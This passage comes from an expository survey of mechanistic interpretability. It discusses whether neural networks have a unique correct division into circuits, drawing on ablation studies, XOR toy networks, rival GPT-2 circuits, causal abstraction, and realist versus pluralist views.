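- Researchers can ablate the components that an input doesn't need, in any combination, without changing the output.
- Repeating the analysis gives the same components.
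- The components allow the shortest description of the network.

Only the second refers to people, but the others also leave room for choice. For instance, the architecture defines attention heads, but pairs of heads can act as virtual attention heads. Ablation results depend on the replacement value. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small Qwen model answering questions about capital cities. Zeroing them reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, but replacing their values with those from other questions hardly changed it. The neurons had nearly the same activations on every question, so the model depended on them but got no detectable information from them about the particular city.

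Even "smallest" has several meanings. Hadad and colleagues define four and illustrate them with the full version of their toy network. Its six components output *x*₂, *x*₁, *x*₁, *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂, *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂ and 0, where ⊕ stands for XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines these outputs with XOR, so the repeated terms cancel and only *x*₂ remains.

| Meaning of "minimal" | A circuit that qualifies |
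|---|---|
| At least one component is indispensable | All six components |
| Every component is indispensable | *x*₂, *x*₁ and *x*₁ |
| Removing any set of components breaks the circuit | *x*₁ and *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂ |
| No working circuit has fewer components | *x*₂ |

The circuits in the last two rows give the right output on every input and have no component in common.

#### A head with two jobs

Suppose one attention head copies names in stories and closes quotation marks in code, using separate directions for each, and that the two jobs never occur together. The head is one component if we divide the network by its architecture, but two if we divide it into parts that people can understand.

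Neither counting active components nor ablation shows whether the head is one component or two. One component is active on each input under either division, and the result of ablation depends on which division we choose. If we treat the head's jobs as two components, we can remove the quotation-mark component during a story without changing the output, but if we treat the head as one component, there is nothing unnecessary to remove.

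Which parts of a network are stable depends on what researchers repeat. Every analysis of the same network will find the same head. But if they retrained the network from a different random start, the two jobs might end up in different heads, and then the jobs would be the stable parts.

The shortest description depends on what we want to describe. Suppose each of the head's two jobs takes 100 bits to specify. Describing the whole network takes 200 bits for this head, whether we count it as one component or two. Describing what the network did on one story takes 200 bits for the head if it is one component, but 100 if it is two and we can leave out the one for quotation marks. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) uses description length as its standard for dividing a network's weights. Bushnaq and colleagues build on that work and still ask what kind of description should be short.

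#### A backup head

Some heads have a noticeable effect only when another head is disabled. Wang and colleagues ablated the three main name movers in GPT-2 small and found eight backups. McGrath and colleagues later described a similar "hydra effect", where another component takes over after researchers ablate an important head or layer.

Suppose head B does nothing while head A is active, but performs most of A's function when A is removed. A circuit that includes A but not B reproduces the model's normal behaviour, so anyone who wants few active components will leave B out.

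Parameter decomposition would probably leave B out too, even though it tests many combinations of ablations. It ablates only the pieces estimated to be unnecessary, so A's pieces always stay in place and B never takes over. The completeness test that Wang and colleagues used would reveal the omission because it removes A.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) looked for omissions of this kind by ablating the same piece in a decomposed circuit and in the full model. A smaller effect in the full model suggests that the model has a backup the circuit lacks. A decomposition for Python code using the numpy and pandas libraries seemed complete. Another, for CSS (a language for styling web pages), seemed to miss some redundant mechanisms, which were in the part of the weights that the pieces leave out. These results are preliminary because the test worked for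 only a small fraction of the pieces.

The head with two jobs is a bigger problem for the idea of a best division than the backup head, because we disagree about what its components are. With the backup head, we can agree that A and B are components and on what each does, and still disagree about whether the circuit should explain just normal behaviour or also what happens after damage.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

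Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data could determine its parameters uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call an explanation identifiable if no incompatible explanation meets the same standards.

They tested this on networks small enough to check a very large number of candidates. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and they trained it to compute XOR. They searched for explanations in two ways:

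- They ran every possible subnetwork on its own, with everything else deleted, and 85 gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons of each subnetwork as logic gates, such as AND and OR. On average, they found 535.8 interpretations per subnetwork, or 45,543 in total.
- They took two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and searched for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate gates. They tested each match by changing the neurons' values and checking that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

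A neuron can match more than one logic gate. Suppose it adds its two inputs, giving 0 for (0, 0), 1 for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 2 for (1, 1). It computes OR if we count any activation above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we set the threshold at 1.5. Saying that it adds its inputs would cover both, but the experiment allowed only logic gates as interpretations. Some of the 45,543 interpretations may therefore be partial descriptions of the same computation, although Méloux and colleagues consider most of them incompatible.

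Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with subnetworks, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Choosing the sparsest circuit didn't single out one explanation either.

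The number fell when a network had to compute several gates at once, up to about four. A network that computes only XOR on two inputs has spare capacity and little behaviour to explain, so many explanations fit. Language models have far more behaviour to constrain an explanation, but also far more parts. Nobody can count every circuit in a large network, but Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network that is larger than the XOR ones and distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

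### Many working circuits in language models

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for different circuits that perform the same task. After finding one for the Mary-and-John task, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each got every answer right with all other edges set to zero. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of their combined edges. The team then ran this search 20 times, finding circuits that averaged 929 edges and had only 11 in common. Without the penalty, 20 searches from different random starts produced circuits with only 20 edges in common.

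Their theoretical explanation is that many edges each contribute a little to the same answer, which means many different sets of edges can produce it. Suppose eight edges each add 1 to the logit of "Mary", and a total of at least 4 makes the model prefer "Mary" to "John". Any four edges are enough, so there are 70 minimal circuits, and 35 pairs of them have no edge in common.

Yet this example has one simple and complete explanation, which is that eight edges each add 1. Searching for a small sufficient circuit is a poor way to find the right division of a network, because many circuits can be sufficient even if only one division is right.

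A second experiment by Yavuz came close to this additive picture. Each question required two steps, such as from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Yavuz took 12 neurons and, for each of their 4,096 subsets, replaced the activations with those from a question whose answer was the intermediate step. Replacing all 12 usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer ("Simba") to the final one ("Scar"). Where it did, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do the same in 3 of 10 cases for a Qwen model, 7 of 10 for a Llama model and 7 of 8 for a Gemma model.

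The neurons' effects mostly added up, although their combined effect was usually somewhat less than the sum. Separate sufficient subsets were more common when the model had only a slight preference for the right answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it had a strong one (4 of 13). We would expect this if the effects add, since it takes fewer neurons to overturn a slight preference. But Yavuz chose the cutoff between slight and strong preferences after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a new test.

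Chen, Jin and colleagues interpret their results differently, arguing that the rival circuits, unlike backup heads, are all active when the model runs normally. One of their circuits gives reason to doubt this. It has only three edges, which connect the input to the first MLP layer, that layer to the values of one attention head, and the head to the output. It chooses the right name 86.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues classified this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the logits of the names it attends to. Because the circuit zeroes the head's query and key inputs, the head must attend equally to every position. It would then lower "John", which occurs twice, more than "Mary", which occurs once. This is probably why the circuit works, but in the full model the head doesn't spread its attention evenly.

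Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or more, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. The team could also find good circuits with none of the three edges, but only by splitting the sentences into two groups by the order of the names. Within each group, the right name is always in the same position, so a circuit could succeed by using position alone.

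Circuits agree more when they have to reproduce more of the model's behaviour. With another search method, the lowest overlap between two circuits was 6.4% when they only had to choose the right name, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every token. Chen, Jin and colleagues suggest that the stricter requirement makes the search keep edges that have nothing to do with the task, but it may also rule out shortcuts. Circuits with different edges may still compute the same thing, as the 75 Pythia circuits seemed to.

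### Consistency and specificity

A circuit that describes how a model performs a task should contain mostly the same components across examples of that task, and different components from the circuits for unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani call these properties consistency and specificity in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, and compare them for different kinds of node. They studied five models on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, the Mary-and-John task and science questions.

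For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they scored every node by its estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the nodes kept for at least half the examples. They measured consistency as the average share of an example's kept nodes that belonged to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they ablated the task's own circuit and then each other task's circuit. If the first ablation lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points and the others lower it by an average of 20, the specificity gap is 30 points.

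| Nodes | Scoring method | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

EAP-IG averages gradients between two prompts, much as Marks and colleagues did. The circuits of heads and MLP layers were consistent, but removing a task's own circuit hurt performance on it only about as much as removing another task's circuit. The neuron circuits were less consistent, but removing a task's own circuit did more harm than removing another's.

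We should partly expect this when nodes differ in size. If two examples use different neurons in the same MLP layer, they share a layer node but no neuron nodes. Removing the layer also removes everything else it does. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 nodes, 14 of them MLP layers.

In Gemma 2 2B, the only model where Li and Subramani tested them, learned features did not clearly combine the two advantages, although they are finer than layers and are supposed to have clearer meanings than neurons. Feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

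Changing the scoring method also altered the circuit, and by more than changing the task did. Circuits from EAP-IG and RelP for the same task, with heads and MLP layers as nodes, had an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits from EAP-IG for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

A better division could still exist. Li and Subramani point out that models may reuse general-purpose components for many tasks, in which case low specificity would reflect how the model works rather than a failure of the method. But the results are strong evidence against treating any one of these circuits as how the model's computation is really divided.

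Newer methods haven't solved the problem. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reports that the first method for dividing a network's weights recovered the known mechanisms of toy models only within a very narrow range of training settings. Later versions are less sensitive to those settings, but the pieces they produce still vary from one training run to another, as transcoder features do.

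### Causal abstraction

One response is to ask whether a proposed algorithm is a correct simplification of the network, rather than look for a unique set of parts. Causal abstraction makes this question precise. An explanation consists of an algorithm and a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The simplification is correct if changing the activations, running the network and then applying the mapping gives the same result as applying the mapping first and then making the corresponding change in the algorithm.

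Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the proposed algorithm first computes *S* = *x* + *y* and then outputs *S* + *z*. We think a particular group of neurons represents *S*. To test this, we run the network on (1, 2, 3) but give those neurons the activations they have on (4, 5, 0). In the algorithm, *S* changes from 3 to 9, so the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps where the network's output matches the algorithm's.

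A different algorithm might first compute *T* = *y* + *z*. If the same neurons represented *T*, the swap would set *T* to 5, and the output should be 1 + 5 = 6. The experiment can therefore distinguish the two algorithms, even though they always give the same answer in normal use.

Several causal abstractions of one network can be true at the same time. For example, a network might be correctly described as adding three numbers and, in more detail, as adding the first two and then the third. These descriptions don't conflict, because the more detailed one implies the other.

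The test can also accept conflicting algorithms, as it did with the 159 perfect matches in the XOR network. Méloux and colleagues reply that interchange intervention accuracy implements only part of the theory of causal abstraction. The full theory requires the algorithm to account for every state of the network, with a justification for anything left out. This requirement would exclude many partial matches, but it is much harder to check in a language model.

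The same kind of test can support different units. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) divide representations into "fillers", such as the word "cats", and "roles", such as the subject of a sentence. They multiply the vector for each filler by the vector for its role, add up the products and apply a linear transformation. Replacing a network's own representations with the result hardly changed its behaviour. They also edited the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

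A circuit of features might need separate features for "cats as subject" and "cats as object". McCoy and colleagues think this is unlikely, because their method also worked for combinations of words and roles they had left out when fitting it. However, their units divide what a vector represents, not the steps that produce it, so a full explanation might also need units that divide those steps.

### Comparing interpretations without naming them

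In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two models share an interpretation, rather than what that interpretation is. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

They can't list all those models, so they sample. They find the components of a model that don't affect the task and alter them. Each altered copy should have the same interpretation as the original. They then check whether a model's internal representations are more similar to those of its own altered copy or to those of the model it is being compared with. If the two models share an interpretation, both results should be about equally likely.

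In each round, they make this comparison once for each model. If *s* is the number of times that the model's own copy is at least as similar, over *n* rounds, the score is

1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|

With 100 rounds, there are 200 comparisons. If the model's own copy is closer in 110 of them, the score is 1 − |1.1 − 1| = 0.9. If it is closer in all 200, the score is 0.

The method worked well on a task with known answers, deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Sun and Toneva wrote six transformers for this task, four that sort the numbers and two that count them, and made 100 variants of each. Variants of the same program had high scores. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflected partial similarity.

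On the Mary-and-John task, Sun and Toneva compared models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. The average score was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, compared with 0.13 between the families. Earlier studies had also found different circuits in the two families. If the result holds up, researchers could interpret a small model and apply the interpretation to a larger one in the same family.

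But Sun and Toneva used circuits from those earlier studies to decide which components they could safely alter, so any error in those circuits would carry over into their results. Models in the same family also have similar architectures and training data, which alone could make their representations similar. The definition of equivalence still depends on a chosen level of detail, and Sun and Toneva show that defining it without one leads to absurd results.

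### Realism and pluralism

A realist about mechanisms believes that a network has certain parts whether or not anyone finds them. The researchers who developed parameter decomposition lean toward this view, with reservations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* makes a conditional claim: if networks consist of a unique set of mechanisms, the method can recover them only when the network's weights are approximately a simple sum of those mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues describe pieces that meet all their criteria as strong candidates for the "ground truth" mechanisms. They add in a footnote that this requires accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

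Realists can attribute much of the disagreement between circuits to weak tests. The eight-edge example supports them, since its 70 minimal circuits all follow from one simple fact. So do the experiments where explanations became fewer, or more alike, as the network or the circuit had to do more. But weak tests don't explain the problem of the head that has two jobs. We could know its every weight and every input that activates it and still not know whether to count it as one component or two.

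Pluralists accept that different purposes call for different units. Méloux and colleagues note that this is a familiar position in the philosophy of science. Several explanations of the same thing can be compatible because they answer different questions or simplify in different ways. Whole attention heads may be suitable units for finding which parts of a model move information between positions, but removing one fact without damaging others will need smaller units.

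But pluralism doesn't account for everything in the XOR experiment, because Méloux and colleagues fixed both the behaviour to explain and the kind of explanation allowed. For the remaining conflicts, they discuss a pragmatic position, which they trace to philosophers such as Bas van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein. On this view, an explanation needs to be useful for prediction or control, and it doesn't matter if another is equally useful.

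Interpretability researchers have disagreed over the same point. Makelov and colleagues (2023) warned that some interventions work by activating pathways that are normally dormant, and so misrepresent how the model produces its answers. Wu and colleagues (2024) replied, among other things, that their explanations still let researchers predict and control the model. That may be enough for a pragmatist, but not for someone who wants to know what the model normally does.

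Physics has cases where the choice may never be settled. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Philosophers call this underdetermination, and Méloux and colleagues suggest that interpretability may have the same limit.

Many rival circuits, however, can be distinguished by experiment because they imply different results. A circuit that omits a backup head implies that ablating the main head will destroy the behaviour, and the experiment shows that it doesn't. The omission matters a great deal when removing a dangerous ability from a model, but hardly at all when explaining a single answer.
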